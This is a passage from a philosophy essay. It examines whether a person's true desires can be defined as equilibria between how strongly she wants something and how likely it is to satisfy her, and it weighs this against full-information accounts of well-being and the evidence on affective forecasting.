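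These cases show that defining a person's true desires by equilibrium is different from defining them as whatever she would want after thinking it over for long enough. The fading-pleasure case has an equilibrium, but the Mara in the table never settles, however long she reflects. She would want to play with strength 1 or 7, depending on when we stopped her. In the original threshold case, with its jump at 3, reflection does end, but where it ends depends on where it started. From 0 she settles at 1, and from 4 she settles at 7.

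Kusser and Spohn can accept this because they regard decision theory as a set of laws about which strengths of belief and desire can exist together in a rational person, not as instructions for computing utilities. Equation (3) is then a test that a desire passes or fails at a given moment, however the person came by it. This definition is cleaner than one that depends on the course of somebody's thoughts, but a desire can meet the condition even if the person would never find it by reflecting.

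Mara might notice that her adjustments keep repeating, give up on them and do the algebra. She would then know that the answer is 3.25, but she would still have to come to want the violin that much.

### Desires that control other desires

When Kusser and Spohn say that a person derives one desire from others, they mean that her other desires and her beliefs determine its strength. In the threshold case, Mara's desire may have a strength of either 1 or 7, even though in both cases satisfaction is worth 10 to her and her beliefs about how the violin would affect her are the same.

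Mara's desire for satisfaction still matters, since it excludes every strength except those two. In Kusser and Spohn's terms, this desire controls her desire for the violin. A controlled desire must change if it is not in equilibrium with the desire that controls it.

They take this to show that the usual classification of desires has too few categories. Mara wants the violin largely because of what she expects from it, so her desire is extrinsic in everyday terms. But she can't calculate its strength as she could with other extrinsic desires. Her desire for satisfaction is intrinsic, but she can't use it as a premise in the ordinary way.

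Once the strength of a controlled desire is settled, ordinary deliberation can resume. Suppose that renting a violin would give Mara a 0.9 chance of taking it up, would otherwise lead to nothing, and has a cost that she weighs at 2. If she wants to play with strength 7, the expected value of renting is 0.9 × 7 − 2 = 4.3, so she should rent. If she wants to play with strength 1, it is 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1, so she shouldn't. Two people with the same beliefs and the same basic desires could therefore rationally make opposite decisions about renting.

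The line between deriving a desire and controlling it is less clear when there is only one solution. When wanting helped only gently, Mara's other numbers fixed the strength of her desire at 3.33, which looks like a derivation by the strict standard. Kusser and Spohn say that even then the method is very different from the ordinary one, and they are right, since Mara can't simply work backwards from effects to causes. But this difference matters much less than the discovery that beliefs and basic desires can leave the answer open.

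Kusser and Spohn point out in a footnote that a person whose desire and satisfaction don't match can sometimes control the satisfaction instead of the desire. She can learn to enjoy what she has by attending to different things, or by thinking less of the pleasures she is missing. They say that we shouldn't dismiss this as irrational. Suppose that Mara's chance of satisfaction is 0.3 + 0.04x, as before, but her desire for the violin has strength 5 instead of the equilibrium value of 3.33. She could lower the desire. Or she could raise the value she places on the particular contentment of playing from 10 to 12, and her desire would then be in equilibrium at 5, since −1 + 12 × 0.5 = 5.

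Both repairs satisfy the equation, so it does not distinguish a person who pursues what she enjoys from one who has talked herself into enjoying what she pursues.

### Reasons that support a desire

Mara may say that she wants to rent a violin because she wants to play, and that she wants to play because she would enjoy it. Both are good answers, but Kusser and Spohn argue that they give different kinds of reasons. Her wish to play is a premise from which she derives the wish to rent an instrument. Her belief that she would enjoy playing supports a desire she already has, by showing that the desire is in equilibrium.

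On a common view in the philosophy of action, a rational person's reasons for wanting or doing something also cause her to want or do it. Kusser and Spohn accept this for reasons that serve as premises. But they say that reasons supporting an equilibrium can at best cause someone to keep a desire, not to have it in the first place.

The threshold case supports them. Suppose Mara wants to play the violin with strength 1. She may correctly believe that she would very probably enjoy it if she wanted it badly. This belief doesn't make her want it badly. It doesn't even show that she should, because playing is worth 1 to her as she is. People in her position tend to say they wish they were the sort of person who was keen on that kind of thing.

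As a general claim, though, it seems too strong. When wanting helps only gently, Mara has a 0.3 chance of enjoying the violin even with no wish to play it. That chance is worth 3 to her, which outweighs the effort, so her beliefs give her a reason to start wanting it, just as a trusted friend's recommendation can. But they can't move her from one equilibrium to another, so the claim holds only for a person who is already in equilibrium.

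### Broome's reply

Broome (1994), in *The mutual determination of wants and benefits*, accepts that how much a person wants something often affects the pleasure or other benefit they will get from it, and that this benefit should in turn affect how much they want it. Kusser and Spohn hold that decision theory cannot cope with this mutual dependence, but Broome maintains that it can do so easily.

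His verdict has much in its favour. Equation (3) calculates the violin's value as decision theory calculates any other, by weighting utilities with probabilities. The new feature is that the unknown appears on both sides, but economists have long solved equations like that. The price of wheat, for example, depends on how much farmers grow, which depends on the price they expect, and no one treats this circularity as a fault in the arithmetic. If decision theory consists of laws about which beliefs and desires fit together, as Kusser and Spohn themselves say, then equation (3) looks like another of those laws.

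Anyone who takes this line has to be careful about the role of x, because one quantity can be both something a person has preferences about and a cause of those preferences. Broome (1993) draws this distinction in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*. In his example, comfort is addictive, so the more of it you have, the more you care about it compared with excitement. Someone who has 60 units of comfort prefers 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement to 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. Someone who has 40 units of comfort has the opposite preference.

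Broome shows that it is worthless to compare the two situations by putting the actual amount of comfort into the formula for her preferences and seeing which scores higher, because the same preferences can have several equally accurate formulas. Of the two formulas he gives, one scores the situations exactly equal, and the other puts the situation with less comfort well ahead.

In equation (3), the strength of Mara's desire is likewise a cause, here of her satisfaction. Her chance of satisfaction rises with x, but that doesn't mean she likes wanting things. Her case is easier than the addict's in one respect, because satisfaction is worth 10 to her however much she wants the violin, which gives her a fixed scale.

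Even so, "easily" is hard to accept for every case. The word is fair where wanting helps only gently, because a line of algebra removes the difficulty. In the threshold case, a decision theorist can solve the equation and still not know how much Mara should want to play. The theorist needs a further rule, such as choosing the highest equilibrium, and the ordinary theory contains no such rule because none was needed before.

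The anxious player is harder still. Equation (3) requires her to want to play as much as playing is worth to her, given how strongly she wants it. A decision theorist might instead treat the strength of the desire as something to choose, and look for the best combination of playing and wanting to play. With the sharp drop at 3, that would be to play while wanting it with a strength of, say, 2. She would then have a 0.8 chance of satisfaction, and playing would be worth 7 to her, so equation (3) would require a strength of 7 rather than 2. How much Mara should want the violin can therefore mean either how much it would be good for her to want it or how much it is worth to her given how much she wants it, and an answer to one need not be an answer to the other.

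Spohn (2012) later faced a similar choice in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, which develops what he calls reflexive decision models. These models include the person's own beliefs, desires and intentions among the causes of what happens. In one example, he imagines a world where smoking is harmless but the desire to smoke causes lung cancer. He concludes that a rational person in that world would neither smoke nor want to.

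Equation (3) gives a different result. Suppose that smoking is worth 2 for its own sake, cancer is worth −100, and any desire to smoke raises the chance of cancer from 0 to 0.1. If someone wants to smoke, smoking is worth 2 − 10 = −8, so she shouldn't want to. If she doesn't want to smoke, smoking is harmless and worth 2, so she should want to. Like the anxious player, she has no equilibrium. Spohn reaches his answer by comparing combinations of desire and action. Wanting to smoke and smoking is worth −8, while doing neither is worth 0.

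Spohn insists that these models stay within causal decision theory. To that extent he has moved towards Broome's position that the existing theory can handle desires that are themselves causes. But the theory needs more information than usual, and someone has to decide whether to evaluate the desire by its effects or by its fit with its object. The 1992 argument now supports only the more modest claim that a person's beliefs and basic desires may not determine how strongly she should want something else.

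## Replacing mistaken beliefs with true beliefs or objective probabilities

So far, the probabilities in equation (3) have been Mara's own estimates. A desire in equilibrium under a person's own estimates is rational, but it may not be a true desire, because the estimates may be wrong. The third step is to replace them with correct ones and solve the equation again.

### Rational desires and true desires

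In the threshold case, Mara believes that she has a 0.8 chance of enjoying the violin if her desire to play has a strength of 3 or more, so she wants to play with strength 7. Suppose the chance is really 0.6. Then playing is worth −1 + 10 × 0.6 = 5 to her if her desire meets the threshold. Since 5 is above the threshold, it is an equilibrium. The half-hearted equilibrium at 1 remains, but the definition uses the highest equilibrium, so Mara's true desire has strength 5. Her actual desire is two units too strong, although she reasoned correctly from her beliefs.

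A bigger mistake could remove the keen equilibrium altogether:

| Real chance of enjoyment from strength 3 up | What the violin is worth at those strengths | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 | 1 and 7 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1 and 5 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 0.35 | 2.5 | 1 only |

If Mara learned that the chance was 0.35, she would first lower her desire from 7 to 2.5. But her desire would then be below the threshold, where her chance of enjoyment is only 0.2, so she would have to lower it again, to 1.

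Even without a threshold, the circle can magnify the effect of a mistake. In the example where wanting the violin only slightly raised Mara's chance of enjoying it, that chance was 0.3 + 0.04x and her equilibrium was 3.33. If the real chance is 0.1 lower at every strength of desire, the equation becomes x = −1 + 2 + 0.4x, and x is about 1.67. The 0.1 drop by itself would lower Mara's desire by only 1, but her desire falls by 1.67 because wanting the violin less also makes her less likely to enjoy it.

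Mistakes in the other direction are harder to discover. Suppose the keen player's chance is really 0.6 but Mara thinks it is 0.35. Given her beliefs, her desire to play should have strength 1. She starts playing half-heartedly and probably doesn't enjoy it, just as she expected. Her experience gives her no reason to suspect that her true desire has strength 5.

A desire can also be true without being rational. If Mara believed that the chance was 0.8 but, for no good reason, her desire to play had a strength of 5, that strength would be right only by luck.

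Kusser and Spohn say that equation (3) provides new grounds for criticising desires, and that the criticism relies on the person's own standards, not moral ones. Correcting the probabilities brings in facts Mara may not know, but satisfaction still has a value of 10 because that is its value to her.

People often confuse rationality with truth when they criticise behaviour. In *Wie kann die Theorie der Rationalität normativ und empirisch zugleich sein?* (how the theory of rationality can be both normative and empirical), Spohn describes a man who sees a black cat cross his path, believes that this makes an accident more likely, hurries home and doesn't dare go out again that day. His behaviour is entirely rational given his superstition, and people who call him unreasonable are really objecting that the superstition is false. Spohn argues that we need the subjective standard, which judges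 behaviour by the person's own beliefs, to explain what people do, since the man stays at home because of his beliefs about cats, not the facts about them.

In Spohn's quite different example of an irrational desire, a woman keeps wanting to return to her usual holiday home although she has noticed that it bores her. She has the right information, but it doesn't change her desire.

In the same paper, Spohn says that anyone who judges people by the "right" desires, instead of the ones they have, has moved from rationality to morality. This doesn't threaten the idea of a true desire. Mara's true desire has strength 5 rather than 7 because of a fact about her chance of enjoyment. Telling her that she ought to want it with strength 9 because music is noble would be the kind of judgement Spohn has in mind.

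Having true beliefs isn't quite enough, though. Spohn imagines a driver who spends two hours trying to start his car and then calls a tow truck, when all he had to do was move the gear lever. He may not have known that the lever mattered, or he may have known but not thought of it, in which case he already had the true belief he needed. The correct probabilities in equation (3) must therefore reflect the relevant facts whether or not they would have occurred to Mara.

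### A losing ticket

Kusser and Spohn mention true beliefs and objective probabilities together, as if it made no difference which of them we used. But suppose that Mara has a raffle ticket with a 0.1 chance of bringing her a satisfaction worth 10, and that the ticket will in fact lose. By the objective probability, it is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. If she had a true belief about the result, it would be worth 0. (Had it been the winning ticket, the two figures would have been 1 and 10.)

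A definition that replaces mistaken beliefs with true ones has to specify which truths count. Suppose a ticket has a 0.1 chance of winning but will in fact lose. "This ticket has a 0.1 chance of winning" and "this ticket will lose" are then both true, and anyone who believed both would ignore the first when deciding what the ticket was worth.

Some of what Kusser and Spohn say favours counting the result, such as their description of genuine desires as those which "actually satisfy us". Counting the result also fits the friend's claim that Ruth had never really wanted a bakery. Suppose that a bakery had a 0.9 chance of making Ruth content, given how much she wanted one, and that she was unlucky. The friend is right if only the result counts, but if the objective probability counts instead, Ruth truly wanted the bakery and it didn't work out.

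Objective probabilities still suit the definition better than true beliefs. If ten people hold tickets in the same raffle and are equally keen to win, it would be odd to say that one has a true desire for a ticket and the other nine have false ones, when nothing about them or their tickets differs before the draw.

Counting only results also causes trouble in equation (3). Every probability becomes 0 or 1, so the violin is worth either −1 or 9 to Mara. Suppose she would in fact enjoy it only if she wanted it with a strength below 3. Then it is worth 9 below 3 and −1 from 3 up, so there is no equilibrium. Requiring continuity doesn't help, because a probability that is always 0 or 1 can only change by jumping. The problem would be milder if her enjoyment came in degrees, since it could then vary smoothly with her desire.

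The drawback of using objective probabilities is that a person can get what she truly desires and be disappointed. She may want something exactly as much as the probabilities warrant, get it, and still have it turn out badly by chance.

### What an objective probability of satisfaction could be

Kusser and Spohn don't define objective probability. It is easy enough to understand for raffle tickets, but less so for one person's future enjoyment of the violin.

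The objective probability might be a physical chance, like the chance that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour. But if the present state of the world already determines whether Mara will enjoy playing, this chance is 0 or 1, and using it is the same as going by the actual result.

The objective probability might instead be a frequency, such as the proportion of similar people who enjoy the violin. But it is hard to decide who counts as similar. Perhaps 40% of adult beginners enjoy it, but 60% of those as keen as Mara do. If we keep adding details, we end up with a group containing only Mara, and the frequency is again 0 or 1. It is also unclear how to tell whether another learner's desire is as strong as hers, since decision theory provides no common scale for different people's utilities.

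The objective probability could also be the one best supported by the evidence, which can differ from chance. If Mara's ticket has lost the raffle but nobody has announced the result, the chance that it won is already 0, while her evidence still supports 0.1. She needs evidence to make decisions, but it is a poor standard of truth, because her true desire for the violin would change whenever somebody published a better survey of violinists, even if nothing about her or violins had changed.

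The most promising option is probably a chance relative to a limited description, as when we say a tossed coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads without considering exactly how it left the thumb. For Mara, the description might include her temperament, her teacher and how much she wants to play. Such a chance can lie between 0 and 1, and it doesn't depend on what anyone has found out. But someone has to choose the description. If one reasonable description gives 0.5 and another gives 0.7, Mara's true desire is 4 by the first and 6 by the second, so the definition is less exact than its equation makes it look.

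### Which belief needs correcting

Like Ruth, Mara could believe simply that the thing she wants will satisfy her, or that it will satisfy her given how much she wants it. In the original threshold case, the second belief is that her chance of being satisfied is 0.2 if her desire is below 3 and 0.8 if it is 3 or more.

Suppose Mara overlooks the effect of her desire and has only the first belief. If she thinks her chance of enjoying the violin is 0.8, she will want it with strength 7, and her chance will actually be 0.8. If she thinks it is 0.2, she will want it with strength 1, and her chance will actually be 0.2. Telling her to replace false beliefs with true ones would be useless, because each belief produces the desire that makes it true.

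Kusser and Spohn say that she can't keep the first belief once she realises this. Taken literally, that is too strong. If Mara is keen, she can know that she will probably enjoy playing because she is keen. Kusser and Spohn themselves say that anyone who has the second belief and is aware of her desire will certainly have the first too.

The second belief is the one to correct. It covers every strength of desire, including those Mara doesn't have, so changing how much she wants the violin doesn't make it true. It was wrong, for example, when she thought a keen player's chance was 0.8 and the true chance was 0.6.

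If players who expect less enjoyment also get less, telling Mara that her chance is 0.6 might lower it to 0.5. Her enjoyment would then depend on her beliefs as well as her desire, and equation (3) would need to include both.

### How well people predict their feelings

How often this step matters depends on how often people are wrong about what will satisfy them. Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. *Miswanting* (Gilbert and Wilson, 2000) describes wanting as a prediction of liking, which can be wrong. For example, we order a cheeseburger that looks and smells as cheeseburgers always do, but find we have no interest in eating it. Kusser and Spohn reject the view that wanting is a prediction of liking, but they can still use the evidence about people's expectations.

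In a typical study, people imagine an event, such as their candidate winning an election, and predict how happy they will be some time afterwards. The researchers later ask them how happy they are. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. On average, people overestimated the strength of their feelings by 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized error. In six studies that Gilbert, Wilson and others published in 1998, the figure ranged from −0.10 to 1.06.

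Levine and colleagues suspected that the usual method exaggerates the error in people's predictions of their feelings. Someone who has just imagined an election victory may take "How happy will you feel in general?" to mean "How happy will you feel about the victory?" When researchers later ask how she feels without mentioning the election, she may be thinking about something else.

To test this, they questioned 394 students with a clear preference between Barack Obama and John McCain, three weeks before the 2008 election and again one to three days after it. Some questions were about happiness in general and others about happiness with the result. The students predicted their feelings about the result accurately. They overestimated only when they predicted their general happiness and later reported it without any mention of the election. The 84 studies showed a similar pattern (the figures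 are overestimates in standard deviations):

| What researchers later asked about | Immediately after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 is clearly different from zero. However, few studies asked about the event after a delay, and the 95% confidence interval for their estimate runs from −0.04 to 0.78, so the real error could be large.

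The distinction matters for true desires because people want different kinds of satisfaction. If Mara wants to enjoy herself while she plays, she may predict fairly well whether she will. Ruth hoped that a bakery would make her content with her life, which is much closer to what people mispredict. *Using emotion to guide decisions* gives the common explanation that people think about the central features of an event and neglect the rest. For example, they imagine watching the sun set over the beach, but not the sunburn and wet, sandy clothes.

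In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 people predict each evening how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100, and then asked them up to nine times that day how they felt. People overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points and negative feelings by about 6. When they predicted a whole week, they overestimated their negative feelings by 16 points. In a second study, 69 people each morning named the event they were least looking forward to. On a five-point scale, they expected it to be 0.16 points worse than it was.

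Moeck and colleagues also found that people could predict, but only roughly, which days would be better or worse. When someone predicted that the next day would be 10 points more positive than usual for her, it was on average about 3 points more positive. An earlier meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling likewise found that people are poor at predicting the level of their feelings but good at predicting which will be higher or lower.

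For an ordinary choice, ranking the options correctly may be enough. If Mara overestimates her enjoyment of the violin and of painting by the same amount, she will still choose the one she would enjoy more. In a circular case the absolute level matters too, because a keen equilibrium exists only if her chance of enjoyment is at least 0.4.

These studies compare how people predicted they would feel with how they felt, given how much they actually wanted the thing. Even a perfect prediction would not show that a person knew how she would have felt if she had wanted it more or less, which is what the second belief is about.

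### Correcting students' beliefs

Correcting people's beliefs can change what they want. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes an experiment by Wiswall and Zafar, who asked undergraduates what they expected to earn and how likely they were to graduate in various subjects. They then told the students what people with those degrees earned, and repeated the questions. They found that expected earnings affected the choice of subject, but that students' tastes mattered more.

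The new information consisted of averages, so each student still had to decide how far those averages applied to her. This is again the problem of choosing a comparison group. A gifted programmer who lowered her expectations to match the average might make them less accurate.

Students learn about their own ability from their grades. According to *Assessments in Education* (2022), Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner found that new students were too optimistic about how well they would do, mainly because they overestimated their ability. They revised their beliefs as their results came in, and what they learned about their ability accounted for 40% of drop-outs. But the same review describes a study by Andrew and Hauser in which students changed their expectations only modestly, and only after large changes in their grades.

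In both cases, the corrected beliefs were about pay or ability, which affect satisfaction but are not the same as it. A student who leaves mathematics because she is worse at it than she thought may be right about her ability but wrong about how much she would have enjoyed the subject.

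## Deciding how much information and reflection to assume

If Mara learns that a keen player's chance of enjoying the violin is 0.6 rather than 0.8, her desire to play should fall from 7 to 5. But she may be ignorant of much else, such as what it is like to practise scales every evening, or what sort of person she would be after ten years of it. Kusser and Spohn correct only her beliefs about what would satisfy her, whereas full-information accounts correct much more. Most of these accounts are theories of what is good for a person, but they also bear on true desires. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) argues that people ordinarily use "really want" to mean what we would want with accurate information.

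### What the main accounts correct

Sobel traces these accounts back to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the better of two options is the one preferred by people who know both. Henry Sidgwick developed this idea, suggesting that a person's good could be defined as what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. Ruth would have needed the emotional forecast too, because she could have known exactly how early bakers get up without knowing how she would feel about it by the second winter.

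Heathwood writes in *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005) that Sidgwick was worried about "Dead Sea apples", things we long for that disappoint us once we have them. Sidgwick also assumed that the person thinks she can get the thing, presumably because people tend not to want what they believe they can't have. He did not adopt the definition in the end, as Heathwood points out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), but many later philosophers adopted something like it.

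Richard Brandt thought that people can know a fact and still want things as if they didn't. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he therefore asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. He counts the desires that would survive as rational and the rest as irrational. This therapy might help the woman in Spohn's example who keeps wanting to go back to a holiday home that bores her. She already has the information, but perhaps she would lose the desire if she pictured being bored there on a wet afternoon each time she was about to book.

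Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt wanted this notion to replace talk of the good and the right in ethics, and judges the account unworkable as it stands. One difficulty is that repeated exposure to a fact can change a desire without correcting any mistake. If Ruth spent a month picturing flour mites under a microscope, she might stop wanting bread, even though she had learned nothing about how much she would enjoy eating it.

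The economist John Harsanyi asked what a person would prefer if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. These conditions correct for ignorance, sloppy thinking and panic. Harsanyi held that only a person's own wants and preferences can determine what is good for her, so he presumably didn't think of these corrections as overruling her.

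However, an informed person lacks some of the needs of an uninformed one. crazy88, co-author of a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants to go to a film. It would be good for her to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't want to, because she would already know. Peter Railton avoids this problem by treating the informed version as an ideal advisor and asking what that version would want her actual self to want.

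| Account | Whose desires count | What information | What process | Why the result has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | The person's own, with foresight | What would follow from each option and how it would feel | An accurate forecast | She wants the thing as it is, not as she misimagined it |
| Brandt | The person's own, after treatment | Relevant facts available in her day | Repeated, vivid attention to them | Only facts and logic have changed her desires |
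| Harsanyi | The person's own, in ideal conditions | All relevant facts | Careful reasoning in a suitable state of mind | Nobody else's preferences can settle her good |
| Railton | An informed self's wishes for the actual self | Full, vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances | Reasoning free of error | She would find the result compelling if she were rational and aware |
| Equilibrium definition | The actual person's | Her real chance of satisfaction at each strength of desire | None: the desire fits or it doesn't | The desire matches the satisfaction she herself wants |

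### What an informed Mara would want

When a keen player's chance is 0.6, Mara has equilibria at 1 and 5, and her true desire has strength 5. If she is half-hearted when she learns all the facts, she can go on wanting to play with strength 1 without making a mistake, but if she is keen, she will settle at 5. Sidgwick's and Harsanyi's definitions could therefore give either answer, depending on how keen she was when she learned the facts, unless learning them changed her attitude.

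Railton's version does better here because an advisor can compare a half-hearted Mara with a keen one, and would presumably want her to be keen. That result agrees with the equilibrium definition.

The two accounts give different results for the anxious player, who has no equilibrium. An advisor could want her to play but care only mildly about it, while by the equilibrium definition she has no true desire. The results differ because an advisor picks the desire that would be best for her to have, whereas a true desire has to fit what its object is worth to her.

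Full information can also correct I(A), which equation (3) leaves unchanged. Mara dislikes the effort of practising, so I(A) is −1. Suppose she has never practised for more than ten minutes, and would stop minding the effort if she knew what an hour of practice was like. With vivid information her I(A) would be 0, and playing would be worth 6 to her if she were keen. Equation (3) replaces only the probabilities, so it leaves I(A) at −1 and her true desire at 5.

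Kusser and Spohn could avoid this problem by treating the tedium of practising as another inner state, with its own utility and probability. Mara's mistake would then be a false belief about how likely she is to be bored, which the definition would correct. This seems the right way to apply the equation, but much then depends on what we count as a belief about satisfaction and what we put into I(A).

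### Whether one mind could take in every possible life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. He says nobody can properly judge certain lives without living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. In his 2009 paper he recalls the example of a first kiss. Someone who has experienced many of her possible first kisses can't experience the next one as she would have if she had never kissed anybody.

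Mara would have the same trouble with the violin. If she lived through a career as a soloist and then a year of evening classes, the classes would sound awful to her. If she took the classes first, she might find them delightful. Her final preference could depend on the order in which she learned about her options, and no order is the correct one.

Perhaps she could forget each life before starting the next, then regain all her memories at the end. Sobel considers this the most plausible way for an informed person to gain the experience she needs, but he thinks it fails too. Remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it. Suddenly remembering thousands of lives might also drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody enough like Mara to speak for her would.

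Even if an informed version of Mara could define her true desires, there would be many such versions. People's outlooks change, so the informed version of Mara at 20 may disagree with the informed version of her at 50. As crazy88 explains, the obvious solutions all need more defence. Picking one age looks arbitrary, combining the verdicts requires some way of weighing them against one another, and we can't simply assume that the informed selves would agree.

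Connie Rosati's objection, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), is about personality more than memory. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, sets out her contrast between choosing an ice cream and choosing a life. Your tastes will be the same afterwards whether you eat liquorice ice cream or peach. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to have. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one to the other.

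Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know. If it means everything the person is capable of knowing, he thinks Rosati herself might accept the account.

This is probably the best reply, but it has a drawback. Suppose Ruth cannot imagine boredom. After learning everything she could about bakeries, she would still want one, and the account would imply that a bakery was good for her. Tailoring the information more closely to what a person can take in makes the account less able to correct the people who most need correcting.

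Some accounts do not require full information. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required an accurate imagination but not all the facts. A person may not need to know the boiling point of lead to appreciate what it would be like to be a violinist. These weaker requirements avoid the problem of irrelevant facts, but not the problem of the first kiss, where the information a person needs also spoils her for the next experience.

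Another reply is to let many partly informed selves decide together. The post that crazy88 co-wrote is about coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more. It describes a parliament of versions of one person who vote and make trades. No member has to live more than one life, so the problems about memory disappear, and voting combines the members' different views. But as the post acknowledges, no member has the experience to compare her life with all the others, so the parliament may get things wrong. That may be tolerable in a method for estimating what is good for a person, but it is a much more serious flaw in a definition, which has to give the right answer.

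One could also accept that some lives have no definite ranking. If half of the informed Maras preferred the life of a violinist and half that of a painter, perhaps neither is better for her. We still use the word "bald" even though there are a few borderline cases. This reply is reasonable if the disagreements are few, but Rosati's example suggests that they would arise over the choices that matter most, about what kind of person to be.

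Sobel had softened his position by 2009. He still thought the objections were serious, but he called informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being available.

### When the informed person is too unlike the actual one

Even a perfectly coherent informed self might want things that are wrong for the actual person. In James Griffin's example, which Heathwood quotes, he would enjoy caviar if he had trained his palate, but giving him caviar now would not benefit him. An ideal advisor can allow for this, since she can want caviar for herself without wanting it for him.

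But she might not have his interests at heart. Heathwood suggests that Griffin's advisor might find his ignorance and poor taste pathetic, and wish him ill. In his 1994 article, Sobel raises the related worry that an advisor used to near-perfection might think her actual self better off dead. People might feel the same after a severe brain injury, because they would compare their lives with what they had lost.

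Heathwood objects that requiring the advisor to be benevolent makes the definition circular, because a benevolent person is someone who wants what is good for you. What is good for Mara would then be defined as what someone who wants what is good for Mara would want for her.

Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A blunt woman's advisor would have to feel empathy for her friends to understand how she hurts them by listing their faults, and might then want her to stop. But if the woman feels no such empathy, it is unclear why she should care what this stranger wants. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would want her to.

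Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them. I suspect most would care a little. </br>

Sarch (2010) examines Rosati's five arguments for her premise that nothing can make a person's life better in itself unless that person is capable of caring about it, and concludes that none succeeds. If he is right, the blunt woman's indifference does not show that her advisor is wrong about what is good for her. Her indifference would still matter for true desires, since a theory of what someone truly wants has to take into account what she is able to want.

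Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them, as the blunt woman would if she wished she were kinder. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are among her motives, so an informed version of her would take them into account. This reply helps only if the woman does wish she were kinder. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that the only desires an informed self can reasonably want a person to have are those it could reliably convey to her.

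### Whether these objections apply to the equilibrium definition

The equilibrium definition seems to avoid most of these problems, because it doesn't require anyone to become fully informed. Mara's chance of enjoying the violin at each strength of desire can be a fact even if no mind could know all such facts. Since nobody has to learn anything, the order of learning makes no difference. The standard is the actual Mara's enjoyment, so it doesn't matter if a better-educated Mara would enjoy the violin more or despise the actual Mara for playing it badly.

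This holds only if we use objective probabilities. Kusser and Spohn also speak of "true beliefs", and if we imagine Mara holding true beliefs about every strength of desire, we are again imagining an informed person. Her knowledge might change how much she enjoyed playing, and we would have to decide whether to count her enjoyment with that knowledge or without it.

The words "if she wanted it that much" also bring back a version of Rosati's objection, because Mara could come to want the violin badly in different ways. If an inspiring teacher made her keen, her chance of enjoying it would be 0.8. If she became keen out of rivalry with her sister, it would be only 0.4. Playing would be worth 7 to her in the first case and 3 in the second, and both values are equilibria.

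If the two histories were equally likely, the average chance would be 0.6 and her true desire would have strength 5, as before. But neither of the people she might become would have a desire of that strength. David Velleman similarly objected to Brandt that there may be many ways of changing a person so that she knows everything, and that they may leave her with different desires.

This hardly matters for small changes. We can imagine Mara's desire to play having strength 4 instead of 5 without changing anything else about her. It matters more for larger changes, since a woman who cares only about the violin would differ from Mara in much more than the strength of that one desire.

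The value of satisfaction raises a further problem. Equation (3) gives Mara's enjoyment a utility of 10 because that is how much she wants it. But she has never felt the contentment of playing in a string quartet, so she may want it much less, or more, than she would if she knew how it felt. Correcting the probabilities would not fix this; we would also need something like Sidgwick's emotional forecast, which would bring back some of the difficulties about first kisses.

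The problem is in one respect easier than it is for full-information accounts, which ask an ideal advisor to decide which life she prefers. Advisors with different values may disagree about that even if they have had the same experiences. They would have much less to disagree about if they only had to judge which experience felt better. But Kusser and Spohn do not reduce utility to how good something feels, so they can't rely entirely on this difference.

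### Why anyone should idealise

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch questions the reasons for appealing to informed desires at all. He is criticising the view that things are good for us because we would want them under ideal conditions. Suppose you want to know the time. You have reason to check that your watch has a charged battery, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, you would have no such reason to check the battery, since any reading would be correct.

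Enoch thinks the same applies to desires. If what is good for Ruth doesn't depend on her desires, we have a reason to improve them, since better desires would be a better guide to it. But if her desires make things good for her, it is unclear why we shouldn't use the desires she already has. Philosophers may reply that informed desires give more plausible results. Enoch answers that adding a condition just to get the right results is ad hoc.

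Enoch also rejects an appeal to ordinary practice. People do try to imagine their options fully before they choose, but he thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that some options really are better and that imagination helps to detect them. He concedes that his argument does not refute philosophers who openly propose to revise what we mean by "good". Sobel observes that many of the best-known supporters of informed desires were proposing such a revision.

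Sobel's main answer is that there is an independent fact to get right, but it concerns what the options are like rather than which is better. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream people like best can cleanse their palates between flavours and make sure they are equally hungry for each, without having any idea which flavour they should prefer. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing how badly they would get on, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. She does not, in Sobel's sense, desire the marriage as it would really be.

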